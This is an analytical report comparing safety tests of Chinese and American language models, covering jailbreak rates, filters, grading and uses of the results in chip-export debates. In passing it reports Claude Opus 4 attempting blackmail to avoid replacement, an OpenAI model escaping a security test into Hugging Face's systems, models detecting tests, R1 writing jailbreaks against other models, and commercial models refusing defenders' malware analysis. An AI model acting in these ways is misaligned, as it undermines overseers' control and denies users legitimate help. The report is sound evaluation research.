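| DeepSeek R1 with risk control | 8.5% | 4.3% | 87.3% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 17.6% | 36.4% | 8.9% |
| DeepSeek V3 with risk control | 5.3% | 2.3% | 46.5% |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 22.0% | 30.4% | 57.3% |
| Qwen2.5 72B (Alibaba) | 13.8% | 29.7% | 25.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 10.7% | 26.2% | 21.9% |
| o1 (OpenAI) | 9.0% | 12.1% | 79.8% |

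R1's 86% is lower than Cisco's 100%, but in one respect it is more worrying. Cisco's program could try many wordings and needed only one to work, while DeepSeek picked its jailbreaks at random. An attacker who tried several jailbreaks on the same question would presumably succeed more than 86% of the time.

DeepSeek's weaker attack also produced a much larger gap between GPT-4o and R1 than Cisco's did. Cisco had jailbroken GPT-4o on 86% of its requests, not far behind R1. In DeepSeek's test, GPT-4o gave unsafe answers 30% of the time, about a third as often as R1. Filters could explain part of that gap, since DeepSeek's results include the effect of any that other companies had placed around their models.

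The filter around R1 worked well in this test. It let through fewer unsafe answers with jailbreaks than without, probably because a jailbreak is itself a sign of bad intent, and the first of V3's eleven rules is to look out for them. But V3 only reviews messages that contain a listed keyword. The researchers added jailbreaks to questions they had already written, so the keywords would usually have stayed in. Someone who reworded a question to avoid them might never trigger a review. The filter also makes R1 less useful to ordinary users, as refusals of plain questions rose from 6% to 27%.

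DeepSeek's commentary on these results doesn't always make clear which version of R1 it describes. DeepSeek wrote that R1 "performs exceptionally well" on questions about illegal and criminal behavior. With the filter, 6.6% of R1's answers in that category were unsafe, a low rate. Without the filter, as in the version people download, 28.9% were unsafe, the highest rate of any model tested.

The questions cover 28 topics, including cybercrime, gambling and marriage ethics. None of them concerns biological or chemical weapons, so the test can't confirm or refute what Amodei said about R1.

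### Whether reasoning training made R1 less safe

Cisco had suggested that DeepSeek's training methods damaged R1's safety, but it had no V3 result for comparison. DeepSeek's table includes both models, which share a base model and differ in their later training. Under jailbreaks, R1 gave unsafe answers more than twice as often as V3. The academic study had already found some evidence in April that R1 was "substantially less safe" than V3.

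Cisco's suspicion therefore has more support than Cisco's own evidence gave it. But the later training differed in more than reasoning, and o1, which also reasons in written steps, gave fewer unsafe answers under jailbreaks than any other model tested without DeepSeek's filter. DeepSeek's researchers presume that o1 refuses often because of strict filters on OpenAI's servers. If they are right, o1 might have given more unsafe answers without those filters.

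*DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* also reports that R1 used its reasoning to write jailbreaks that got harmful answers out of R1 itself and out of small open-weight models from Google and Meta. A model that is easy to jailbreak can therefore be used to jailbreak better-defended ones.

DeepSeek's HarmBench results agree with those of its own test. Its researchers sent the plain requests, without Cisco's jailbreaking program, and R1 responded safely to 35% of them. GPT-4o scored 73%, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 83% and o1 84%. DeepSeek attributes R1's low score to copyright-related requests, saying that the model readily produces song lyrics when asked.

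Copyright requests can't explain all of R1's failures. They make up a quarter of HarmBench's text requests, so a model that failed only on those would score 75%. R1 must also have failed on more than half of the other requests. Many of the failures were in its written reasoning, which users can read. When the researchers graded only the final answers, R1 scored 58%, and copyright requests could account for more than half of the remaining failures.

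### What DeepSeek concedes about open weights

In the expanded preprint of *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek acknowledges that people can jailbreak the model and that further training can remove its protections. It rates R1's inherent safety as "moderate", comparable to GPT-4o's.

DeepSeek's model was about as safe as GPT-4o on plain questions, giving unsafe answers 25% of the time, compared with 22% for GPT-4o. When DeepSeek translated its questions into 50 languages, the two models' safety scores were also close, at 74.2% and 75.2%. With jailbreaks, however, DeepSeek's model gave unsafe answers 86% of the time, compared with 30% for GPT-4o.

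DeepSeek also wrote that open models in general face worse jailbreak problems than closed ones, because a locally run copy has no filter. Its own results don't show this for Alibaba's Qwen2.5, a Chinese open-weight model that did about as well as GPT-4o under jailbreaks. Unless a server-side filter was protecting Qwen2.5, R1's weakness was specific to DeepSeek and came neither from open weights nor from being Chinese. DeepSeek did not include an American open-weight model in the comparison.

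### Chinese institutes on biology

Shanghai AI Laboratory, a Chinese research institute, tests Chinese and American models together and sorts them into green, yellow and red zones. Crossing a yellow line is an early warning, and crossing a red line means the risk is unacceptable. The institute's July 2025 report, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, covers seven areas of risk, including biological and chemical weapons, and no model had crossed a red line in any of them. The institute added that no model had crossed the yellow line for cyber attacks or uncontrolled AI research either, but it did not say this about biology.

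This is close to what Anthropic was saying about DeepSeek's models at the time. But a zone is a coarse measure, and a model that refuses most harmful questions can fall in the same zone as one that refuses none.

The institute's February 2026 update, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, covers five areas, but not biology. It adds harder cyber attack scenarios and experiments on agents that go wrong as they extend their own memory and tools.

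Concordia AI, a Chinese social enterprise that works on AI safety, launched a monitoring platform in late 2025 that compares models from 15 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. One of its tests measures how often models refuse harmful biology questions. Refusal rates fell sharply at several Chinese companies when they moved to reasoning models: from 98% to 6% for Tencent's Hunyuan models, from 96% to 7% for ByteDance's Doubao, and from 34% to under 1% for MiniMax. Later models refused more often, and by the end of 2025 Alibaba's Qwen3 and Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking had high refusal rates.

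These are among the most damaging figures on Chinese models and biology, and they come from a Chinese organisation. As with V3 and R1, the company's reasoning model was less safe than the one before it. The recovery suggests the developers could restore refusals fairly quickly once they tried. It also means that a result for one Chinese model is weak evidence about the next one, even from the same company.

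In May 2026, Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China* reported that the first quarter's results showed safeguards against misuse improving and safety against loss of control stagnating. The improvement may not extend far beyond harmful requests made without a jailbreak. DeepSeek V4 Pro reliably refuses those, but nearly every jailbreak attempt against it in *Security Stress Test* succeeded.

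Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.2, has since accepted that refusals are weak protection in an open-weight model. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint publication by Concordia and Z.ai staff, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) write that a small number of harmful training examples can undo safety training. They recommend that developers fine-tune their own models for harmful purposes before release, to see what a capable attacker could get from the weights. They also recommend treating an open-weight model as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a closed one. They cite R1 as an example because stronger reasoning makes misuse more practical in a model that is still easy to jailbreak.

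They rate removing hazardous material from the training data as the best defence, since no one can reactivate knowledge that a model never learned. But a user can still give the model the missing information through a search tool.

Tse and colleagues offer GLM-5.3 as an example of a careful release. Selected security partners tested the model in controlled settings before Z.ai widened access, and it published the weights last. Anthropic's researchers had described the same model as released "without meaningful safeguards". Both accounts can be true, since a staged release gives defenders time to prepare but doesn't make the published weights harder to misuse.

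### R1's score on the Virology Capabilities Test

The Virology Capabilities Test more directly measures how much a model knows about viruses, which none of these refusal figures shows. Its questions describe a laboratory experiment and ask what went wrong or what to do next. The nonprofits SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety led its development.

According to SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, 68 virologists contributed more than 500 questions from their own laboratory work. Other experts reviewed the questions without knowing who wrote them, and SecureBio dropped any that non-experts could answer with a web search. That left 322 questions, 221 with an image and 101 with text only. For a human baseline, SecureBio gave virologists questions chosen to match their stated expertise.

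R1 works only with text, and its reported score of 38.6% is for the text-only questions.

| Model or group | Questions | Score |
|---|---|---|
| o3 (OpenAI) | Full test | 43.8% |
| DeepSeek R1 | Text only | 38.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | Full test | 37.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, October 2024 (Anthropic) | Full test | 33.6% |
| Human virologists | Text only | 22.6% |
| Human virologists | Full test, matched to expertise | 22.1% |

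R1 answered 39 of the 101 questions correctly, or 38.6%. With so few questions, its true rate could be anywhere from about 29% to 49%, a range that includes all three American scores. The comparison is also uneven because the American scores include image questions, which models may find harder. If they do, o3 and the others would have scored higher on text alone. R1 did at best as well as the leading American models and clearly better than the average virologist.

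All but one of the leading models outscored the virologists, the Center for AI Safety reported in its newsletter, and SecureBio dates the first to do so to February 2024, almost a year before R1. Each answer key represents what several experts agreed on, and individual experts matched that consensus less often than SecureBio had expected, which helps explain the virologists' low average. Models are trained on work from across the field, which may make them better at predicting what most experts would say.

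These results favor American models less than Anthropic's results do. On Anthropic's pandemic pathogen tests, R1 had scored about a third as high as Claude Sonnet 3.7. The two sets of questions cover different subjects, and the virology test leaves out some material its makers thought too hazardous. Clark's other comparisons are closer to Anthropic's results, since they mostly put the May version of R1 level with or below the October 2024 Claude model shown in the table.

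A high score doesn't establish uplift. SecureBio points out that every technique in the test is used daily in legitimate research, and that the test does not measure how hazardous a model is. It also argues that public models should not give expert help with the methods most useful for mass harm. R1 gives expert-level answers on virology, but a random jailbreak usually defeats its safeguards, and someone who has edited the weights doesn't need one. The American models in the table scored about as high, though, and as recently as 2024 anyone could have asked one of them a troubleshooting question that sounded like ordinary laboratory work.

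The test has since changed, so new scores are not strictly comparable with R1's. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a November report on a newer model, uses a version with 279 questions, 107 of them text only, and gives an expert score of 21.1% on the text-only questions. The same report describes a second test, which covers laboratory work with human pathogens that biosecurity experts selected for their potential use as weapons. This test is closer to the danger Amodei described, though it too measures knowledge and not whether anyone could carry out an attack.

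### What developers publish about their testing

DeepSeek's September results don't address Clark's complaint about testing before release. The company compared R1 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out a month after R1, and copied some of the other scores from a public leaderboard in April. At least part of the work was therefore done after R1's weights were public and DeepSeek could no longer withdraw them. The results also don't include any test of how much R1 knows about dangerous biology. Anthropic's report on the Claude 4 models, published four months earlier, included such tests.

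The research firm SemiAnalysis found in October 2026 that Chinese developers publish few safety tests. They may run more than they publish, but outsiders can't check unpublished tests.

Developers outside China also fall short in evaluating open-weight models. In a RAND publication, *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) proposed four practices for evaluating such models and reviewed 37 model families released between January 2025 and April 2026. Only one family met all four, and most met none. They argue that developers still use methods designed for closed models, which don't account for the additional risks of open weights. The researchers devised the standard themselves and published it after the models were released, so the result is better evidence of the gap between common practice and their proposal than of negligence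 by any one company.

### Chinese models that notice they are being tested

Some newer models can recognise a test, which gives testers another problem. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, June 2026) reported on experiments by Neo Research, a Singapore laboratory that evaluates AI safety. Neo Research tested models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu (now Z.ai) using scenarios, first developed by Anthropic, in which something threatens a model's goals or its continued operation.

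Within a few months, the Chinese models went from almost never identifying such a scenario as a test to doing so nearly as often as American models. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored almost 80%. DeepSeek's V4 Pro wrote in its reasoning that the situation was probably fictional.

Clement Neo, the laboratory's founder, told Chow that a developer's tests might not reflect how a model behaves in real use if the model can detect them. The effect on the tests that matter most in the American debate is uncertain. A model that detects a test could refuse more than usual, or it could help more freely because nothing real appears to be at stake. Simulated offices like the one in CAISI's hijacking test seem easier to detect than single questions about pathogens, since an invented inbox contains more clues that it is fake. The early results for R1 are probably the least affected, because Chinese models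 showed almost no sign of detecting tests until recently.

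## Whether the comparisons were fair

American testers and DeepSeek itself agree that R1 was easy to jailbreak. It is harder to say whether Chinese models are less safe than American ones, because a tester can measure two models accurately and still compare them badly. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that attack success rates can be compared only if both estimate the same thing and both are accurate. They imagine a medical trial that compares the three-year survival rate on an old treatment with the two-year survival rate on a new one, which would be unfair however many patients took part.

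The table below shows how the four main American tests fare on seven criteria. The Anthropic column uses the figures Clark gave Congress in June 2025, because Amodei gave none on the podcast.

| Criterion | Anthropic, June 2025 | Cisco, January 2025 | CAISI, September 2025 | CAISI, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal deployment conditions | Not stated | Not stated | Unclear, as closed models may have had filters | No, filters on the closed American models only |
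| Equal attack effort | Apparently, with plain questions | Mostly, with one program for all | Unclear, "a common jailbreaking technique" | Yes, best of 30 jailbreaks for each model |
| American open-weight model | None | Llama 3.1 405B | gpt-oss, with no separate score in the release | None in the safeguard tests |
| Grading of content as well as refusal | Separate tests of knowledge | No, any clear attempt counted | Not explained in the release | Detail, but not accuracy |
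| Number of requests | 24 | 50 | Not in the release | 30 cyber requests, 10 exploit tasks, undisclosed number in biology |
| Published method | Very little | Most of it, in a later paper | Little in the release | Most of it, but the questions are private |
| Tester's interest | Competes with DeepSeek and wants chip controls | Sells AI security products | Belongs to the department that runs export controls | Same as in 2025 |

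None of the four comparisons meets every criterion. Cisco's $50 experiment is the only one whose announcement gave a score for an American open-weight model. CAISI's 2026 assessment is the most careful about attacks and the most open about its methods, but it includes no American open-weight model in its safeguard tests and gives the two countries' models different set-ups.

### A filter can produce a tenfold gap

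In an invented example, two companies train their models equally badly, and each model answers 60 out of 100 harmful requests. One company publishes its weights, and the tester runs the model without a filter. The other sells access through its own servers, where a filter stops 90% of the harmful answers, or 54 of the 60. The tester therefore gets harmful answers to 60% of requests from the open model and 6% from the closed one. The filter accounts for the whole difference, but a reader would naturally conclude that the first company had trained its model far less carefully.

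The measured rate is the model's own compliance rate multiplied by the share of answers the filter lets through (0.60 × 0.10 = 0.06). A tester who sees only the final output can't separate the two factors. A model that complies 12% of the time behind a filter that stops half of the answers would also produce a rate of 6%, as would a model that complies 6% of the time with no filter.

In DeepSeek's own test, its risk control system cut R1's unsafe answers under jailbreaks from 86% to 4%. R1 did better than every other company's model with this filter and worse than all of them without it. DeepSeek's service includes the filter and the download does not, so a tester could have put R1 at either end of the ranking by choosing one or the other.

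The same arithmetic applies to CAISI's 2025 figures of 94% for R1-0528 and 8% for the American models. If OpenAI and Anthropic had trained their models no better than DeepSeek had, filters that stopped 91% of the harmful answers would have produced the whole gap. But filters can't explain the result for gpt-oss if CAISI ran it on its own machines.

CAISI's uneven set-up in 2026 was right for one purpose, which was finding out whether the release of GLM-5.2 gave criminals something they could not already get from Claude or GPT-5.5. Criminals who pay for Claude have to get past a filter that those who download GLM-5.2 do not face, so adding a filter to GLM-5.2 or removing Claude's would make the test less realistic. If anything, the set-up understates what criminals can get from GLM-5.2, because they can also remove its trained refusals.

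But the same results can't show that Z.ai trains its models less carefully than Anthropic does, because the American models had their filters on. CAISI ran its capability tests on versions of Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 without their system-level safeguards. It could have sent its cyber and biology requests to those versions too and published both sets of results, which would have shown how much of the gap came from training and how much from filters.

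The results also cannot show whose official service is safer, because that requires testing each model through its developer's own API. Ubicloud, a cloud company, used roughly this design in a 2026 study. It tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6 through their developers' servers in China and Claude Opus 4.8 through Anthropic's API. It also tested an American open-weight model, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, on an American host.

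Many people also use Chinese models through hosts unconnected to the developer. In *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety*, Hall cites a Mozilla report that found seven of the ten most used models on OpenRouter in August 2026 were Chinese and open-weight. Each host decides which filters to add, and CAISI did not test these hosted copies. Avijit Ghosh, a policy researcher at the model-sharing site Hugging Face, told Hall that "safety increasingly depends on the whole system around a model". His employer has an interest in open models, but the filter calculations support his point.

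### More attempts make models look alike

An attack success rate is usually the share of requests for which an attack worked, which can mean that it succeeded on a single try or at least once in several hundred. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a published comparison in which a new attack scored 89% and an older one 31%. The researchers who ran the comparison collected 392 answers to each request for the new attack and had software pick the most promising one, but they collected only one answer per request for the older attack. If a model has a 1% chance of giving a harmful answer on each try, the chance of at least one harmful answer in 392 tries is 1 − 0.99^392, or about 98%.

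The number of tries can reverse a ranking of attacks. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) compared an attack that keeps rewriting the request with one that hides it inside layers of science fiction. On the small open model Vicuna, the rewriting attack led by 32 percentage points when it could use up to 25 answers per request and the fiction attack had only one. When both could use five answers, the rewriting attack trailed by 50 points. The researchers also cut the number of separate searches the rewriting attack could run, so the number of answers may not be the only cause of the reversal.

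They also tried repeating requests without a jailbreak. Llama 2, an older Meta model, refused all 50 harmful requests when they made each one once. When they made each request 100 times, an AI grader judged at least one answer harmful for half of the requests. If every request had the same chance of getting an answer judged harmful, a 0.7% chance per try would produce that result.

Extra attempts also shrink the differences between models. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that one model complies with a harmful request on 50% of tries and another on 5%. After a single try, the first looks ten times as weak. After 50 tries, the rates are practically 100% and 92%, and an attacker with time for that many tries would hardly notice the difference. A test with one try per request fairly represents casual misuse, but it exaggerates the protection that the better model offers against someone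 persistent.

Cisco's and CAISI's results for DeepSeek aren't directly comparable, because Cisco counted a request as jailbroken if any of its program's many wordings worked, while CAISI's 2025 release mentions a single technique. The difference between Cisco's 100% jailbreak rate for R1 and CAISI's 94% for R1-0528 therefore isn't evidence that DeepSeek's May update made the model slightly safer.

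Cisco treated the models fairly equally within its own test. It ran them at a temperature of 0, where repeating a prompt barely helps an attacker and only rewording it could make a difference. Ordinary users usually have a higher temperature, so asking again may work for them. R1 had already failed on every request, so allowing repeated attempts at a higher temperature could only have raised the American models' failure rates and narrowed the gap.

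CAISI's 2026 method is the fairest of the four on attack effort, because CAISI looked for the most effective of 30 jailbreaks against each model separately. Using the same jailbreak on every model favors any developer that trained against it. Some unfairness may remain, since all 30 were public and a company with a large safety team has probably seen more of them.

### Graders change the size of the gap

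Graders also disagree about what counts as a harmful answer. Nguyen and colleagues ran eight attacks on three open models and judged the answers in three ways. The crudest method counted an attack as successful if the answer contained no stock refusal phrase. Another used an AI grader to check whether the answer refused and how specific and convincing it was. One attack, which translated requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic, succeeded in 144 of 150 cases (96%) by the crudest method but in only four (2.7%) according to the AI grader. The researchers read 50 of the Vicuna model's answers and found that 31 merely translated the request back into English.

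The American debate is about models, though, and their ranking changed less with the grading method than the ranking of the attacks did. Averaged over all eight attacks, Llama 2 was the most resistant of the three models and Vicuna the least under every grading method. But the relative gap between them varied greatly. By the crude count, attacks succeeded about twice as often against Vicuna (87%) as against Llama 2 (45%). According to the AI grader, they succeeded nearly five times as often (47% compared with 10%).

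For individual attacks, even the ranking of the models could change with the grading method. Against an attack called PAIR, Llama 2 was the most resistant model under two of the three grading methods and the least resistant under the third. Nguyen and colleagues had no human verdicts to check the graders against, so they could not tell which was right.

Even a consistent grader can be unfair if it makes different mistakes on different models. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two models each give harmful answers half of the time, and the grader judges 80% of each model's answers correctly. Its mistakes are mostly false alarms for the first model and mostly missed harmful answers for the second, so it reports harmful answer rates of 60% and 46%. This also happens in practice. An earlier study found that its graders often mistook one of Claude 2.1's safe responses for a harmful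 one, but rarely made this mistake with other models.

Errors of that size could account for a gap like the one between Cisco's results for R1 and GPT-4o, but only implausibly large errors would make two equally safe models score 94% and 8%.

R1 shows users its written reasoning, so graders have to decide whether to count it. In DeepSeek's own HarmBench test, R1's score depended heavily on that decision. OpenAI hides most of o1's reasoning, so a grader can't mark o1 down for the hidden part. Cisco doesn't say in its post which parts of R1's output it counted. It makes sense to count the reasoning, since an attacker can read it, but the comparison with o1 then partly reflects what each company chose to display.

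CAISI's two scores in 2026, for compliance and for detail, improve on counting refusals alone. But CAISI does not say how often its AI graders were wrong, or whether they made more mistakes on some models than on others. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend that testers report both.

### Llama and gpt-oss as controls

Open Chinese models and closed American ones differ in both country and openness. Including an American open-weight model in the comparison helps separate the two, and Cisco and CAISI each did so in their 2025 tests. In Cisco's test, Llama 3.1 did about as badly as R1, but in CAISI's, gpt-oss was far more resistant than R1-0528, if Ticong's range of 5% to 12% for the American models covers it. The gpt-oss result would then undercut Hartford's view that open models in general have fewer layers of safety.

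Cisco and CAISI used different attacks, so Llama and gpt-oss can't be compared through these two tests. Cisco later tested both families with the same attacks. *Death by a Thousand Prompts* (Chang, Conley and colleagues, 2025) tested eight open-weight models with 1,024 single messages each and with attacks that built up over a conversation.

| Model | Country | Success rate, single messages | Success rate, conversations |
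|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 2 | France | 22% | 93% |
| Llama 3.3 70B (Meta) | US | 17% | 87% |
| Qwen3 32B (Alibaba) | China | 13% | 86% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | China | 18% | 80% |
| Phi-4 (Microsoft) | US | 6% | 54% |
| GLM-4.5-Air (Z.ai) | China | 7% | 48% |
| gpt-oss-20b (OpenAI) | US | 6% | 40% |
| Gemma 3 1B (Google) | US | 15% | 26% |

DeepSeek's model and Meta's Llama again had similar results. The difference between them on single messages is small enough to be due to chance, and Llama did worse in conversations. OpenAI's gpt-oss was clearly more resistant than DeepSeek's model in both kinds of test. So the particular attacks used in the earlier tests probably don't explain why Llama did poorly and gpt-oss did well.

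The size of DeepSeek's disadvantage is much less certain. V3.1 failed on 18% of Cisco's single messages. It must have failed on at least 94% of requests in CAISI's test, because R1-0528 failed on 94% and NIST called it the most secure of the DeepSeek models. V3.1 was about three times as likely to fail as gpt-oss-20b on Cisco's single messages, and twice as likely in conversations. CAISI's figures imply that it was about eight or more times as likely to fail, if Ticong's range covers gpt-oss. CAISI may have tested the larger gpt-oss model, but differences in the attacks and requests probably explain more of the gap.

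All eight models are open-weight, so openness can't explain why they range from 26% to 93% in conversations. Nationality explains little of the range. The three Chinese models average 71% and the four American ones 52%, but the American ones alone range from 26% to 87%. Z.ai's model was more resistant than Meta's and Microsoft's. The Next Web's article *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* generalizes about open-weight models from the gap between one Chinese model, GLM-5.2, and closed American ones in a separate evaluation.

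Chang and colleagues suggest that the models' results differed because their developers had different priorities. Meta told users that they were "in the driver seat" on safety, and Mistral said its model had no moderation mechanisms. Google and OpenAI put more emphasis on safety in their documents. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes safety as "foundational" to the company's approach to open models. This explanation is plausible, but Chang and colleagues inferred it from what the companies wrote. Gemma 3 1B was the least vulnerable model in conversations, but it is also tiny and may have failed to follow a long attack rather than resisted it.

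Openness may still matter indirectly. A company that expects its customers to add their own filters has less reason to train refusals into the model, and this seems to have been Meta's view. But the company can still train them in, and so can others after the release. Ticong mentions that Huawei and Zhejiang University made a version of R1, which Huawei says blocks nearly all common threats. If the claim is true, other people could fix R1's weakness because its weights were open.

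OpenAI's precautions with gpt-oss achieved less than its score suggests. According to *Can open-weight models ever be safe*, an article from the Brussels think tank CFG, OpenAI delayed the model for more safety testing and trained a copy for malicious tasks to see how dangerous it could become. Paskov and colleagues found that few developers go this far. Yet after the release, users published hundreds of versions of gpt-oss with the refusals removed.

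Anyone who wants harmful answers from gpt-oss can download one of those versions without knowing how to edit weights. For that person, the difference between gpt-oss and R1-0528 in CAISI's test hardly matters. It matters more to a business that runs the original model as a customer chatbot, though Cisco advises even such a business against relying on the model alone. Cisco's *How safe are gpt-oss-safeguard models* says the larger gpt-oss resists single messages better, but that no open-weight model holds up adequately over a conversation without further controls.

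### Too few developers, and interested testers

The number of requests is a lesser problem in most of these tests, because gaps like those between R1 and o1-preview or between R1-0528 and the American models are too large to be due to chance. Smaller differences could be. With CAISI's 30 cyber requests, if one model complied with none, another would have to comply with at least six (20%) for the difference to be statistically significant.

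The tests also covered few developers. Anthropic compared DeepSeek's models with its own. In 2025 CAISI compared DeepSeek with OpenAI and Anthropic, and in 2026 it compared three Chinese companies with the same two American ones. A statement about "Chinese models" or "American models" rests on those few companies, however many questions each model answered. The choice of companies can affect the result more than anything else in the test. In Cisco's first experiment, the gap between R1 and an American model was 64 percentage points if the American model was Claude and four if it was Llama.

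OpenAI and Anthropic also invest unusually heavily in refusals. CAISI did not include Google, Meta or xAI in either of its safeguard comparisons, though Cisco included Google and Meta in its own.

All of the testers had an interest in the outcome. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, and NIST calls it the industry's main contact in the government and a key part of NIST's efforts to "secure and advance American leadership in AI". CAISI also needs the American companies' cooperation, because only they can provide unfiltered versions of their closed models.

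These interests seem to have influenced the selection and presentation of results more than the measurements. Nobody has shown that any of the figures are wrong. CAISI published several results that favored GLM-5.2, and DeepSeek published jailbreak results for R1 that were against its own interest. The choices that favor American companies are easier to miss. CAISI included no American open-weight model in 2026, gave no separate score for gpt-oss in the 2025 release, and placed Lutnick's statement above the findings.

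Outsiders can use the published methods to check some of the comparisons for fairness. A researcher could rebuild most of Cisco's test from public requests and the later paper. CAISI's 2026 report describes the set-up well enough for readers to spot the uneven filters, although outsiders cannot check the private questions. Readers have only Clark's statement and a few counts to support Anthropic's figures.

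### A model that refuses less isn't necessarily more dangerous

Even a fair comparison of refusals would not rank models by danger, because danger also depends on what a model is able to do. CAISI measured hacking skill in both years, and the best American models were ahead of the Chinese ones. Of the four tests, only Anthropic's measured knowledge of dangerous biology, and there too the models that refused more had more of that knowledge. A model that answers fewer questions but has far more dangerous knowledge could well reveal more of it, unless it refuses the questions that matter most. Clark's figures don't show which questions Claude refused. CAISI's detail score comes closer to measuring danger than a count of refusals does, but a confident and wrong protocol for growing a virus could still score high.

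Refusals can also do harm. In the summer of 2026, an experimental OpenAI model broke out of a security test and got into Hugging Face's systems. According to Hall, Hugging Face first tried to investigate with commercial American models, but they refused to analyze some of the malicious code, so the company used a Chinese open-weight model instead. In most of the tests described here, a refusal to analyze malicious code would count in the American models' favor. CAISI's openly malicious cyber requests avoided this problem, but its exploit tasks did not, because a defender might have set the same tasks.

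None of the four tests measured uplift, which can only be measured with human participants. The best laboratory evidence comes from American models. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 novices eight weeks to carry out the core laboratory steps for producing a virus. Half had only the internet, and half also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI with their safety filters off. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) finished, as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

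The difference was not significant, but so few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real one. The researchers estimated that it had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. When they pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

The trial makes it less likely that R1's willingness to answer helped novices much in early 2025. Participants could use American models including OpenAI's o3, which had scored higher than R1 on the virology test. But the result doesn't apply to experts or to the stronger models released since. Hong and colleagues warn against treating it as a worst-case estimate, because newer models make fewer errors in planning experiments and people are getting better at using them. No one has published a comparable trial with Kimi K3 or GLM-5.3.

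## How the results were used to argue for chip export controls

Dario Amodei argued publicly for tighter chip controls before he publicly mentioned Anthropic's biology test. About a week after DeepSeek released R1, he argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that the release made the controls more important. The essay does not mention biological weapons or any safety test. He brought up the test the following week on the ChinaTalk podcast, while giving advice to DeepSeek's engineers, and did not give it as a reason to withhold chips.

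### Amodei's argument for banning the H20

Amodei's first premise is that a model trained with more computing power does better on a wide range of tasks. In his example, a model that costs $1 million to train might solve 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40% and a $100 million model 60%.

Many people thought R1 had refuted the argument for chip export controls, because DeepSeek reported training R1's base model, V3, for about $6 million. Amodei replied that this cost was close to the normal trend. He guessed that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls about fourfold a year, so a model as good as the leading American ones of 2024 should by then have cost three to four times less to train. V3 was worse than those models by about a factor of two, so a cost about eight times lower was to be expected. Companies also spend such savings on training better models, so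 they don't need fewer chips.

Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei expected AI that is smarter than almost all humans at almost everything to arrive in 2026 or 2027 and to require millions of chips and tens of billions of dollars. He expected American companies to have the chips, but thought China could not make enough good ones itself and would get them only if the export controls failed. If that happened, he feared, China could put more of its talent and money into military uses and take a commanding lead. 404 Media's *Anthropic CEO Says Limiting China's Access to AI Chips Is 'Existentially Important'* more critically described this as a choice between all-powerful AI owned by Americans and all-powerful AI owned by the Chinese.

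Safety came up on the podcast when Schneider asked how people who had warned against an AI race could support export controls. Amodei answered that if the United States and China were level, neither could risk slowing down. He said that with a two-year lead, the largest he thought possible, American companies could spend six months making sure their own models were safe.

Amodei also wanted the government to ban the H20, a chip the rules still allowed in China. He considered it unsuitable for training a large model from scratch but good at inference, which means running a trained model. Inference mattered because it had become part of training. Reasoning models such as R1 improve by producing huge numbers of answers and learning from the ones that score well.

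This argument for chip controls is about what the Chinese state could do with strong models. It doesn't depend on whether a Chinese model refuses harmful requests, and it hardly depends on open weights. Amodei told Schneider that most of his essay would have been "almost entirely the same, maybe entirely the same" if DeepSeek had offered R1 only through an API. The case for chip controls would still have applied, even though nobody could then have removed the model's refusals.

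The two-year lead now looks like the weakest part of the argument. Clark wrote in September 2025 that R1 had temporarily cut the American lead from 18 months to six, and CAISI later put DeepSeek's V4 Pro about eight months behind. If the United States spent six months of an eight-month lead on safety, it would have two months left. Amodei could reply that two years was a target and that the government had never enforced the controls tightly enough to reach it.

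### The biology test in Anthropic's policy requests

In its March 2025 submission to the White House, Anthropic presented its chip requests separately from the biology result and gave other reasons for them. It wanted the H20 controlled because the chip is good at generating text, which leading training methods increasingly require. To stop smuggling, it wanted countries with a high smuggling risk to sign an agreement with the US before hosting data centers with more than 50,000 American chips. Buyers in many countries could order fewer than 1,700 H100 chips, worth about $40 million, without review, and Anthropic asked the government to lower that limit. It also wanted more funding for the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces the controls.

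In its response to the same request for proposals, OpenAI stressed a different concern, that the Chinese Communist Party could force DeepSeek to compromise critical infrastructure, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic raise alarm over China's Deepseek*. On the day of Anthropic's submission, Axios (2025) reported that Amodei and Clark would meet officials and congressional Republicans the following week to press for stronger export controls.

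Clark linked safety to chip controls more closely in his June testimony to the House Select Committee on the CCP. He said that DeepSeek's models carried the same risks of misuse as American ones but lacked the protections. He also described an experiment in which Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4 sometimes tried to blackmail a fictional executive to avoid being replaced. He said the US could manage that kind of risk at home but not in China. His first recommendation "in light of this" was to strengthen the chip controls.

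An American model's attempt at blackmail can be a coherent reason to limit chip exports to China, even though Clark said that models from every major lab behaved similarly. If all powerful models carry such a risk and American law can reach only the American ones, then slowing down Chinese developers limits the number of risky models outside its reach. This argument doesn't depend on how many harmful requests Chinese models refuse.

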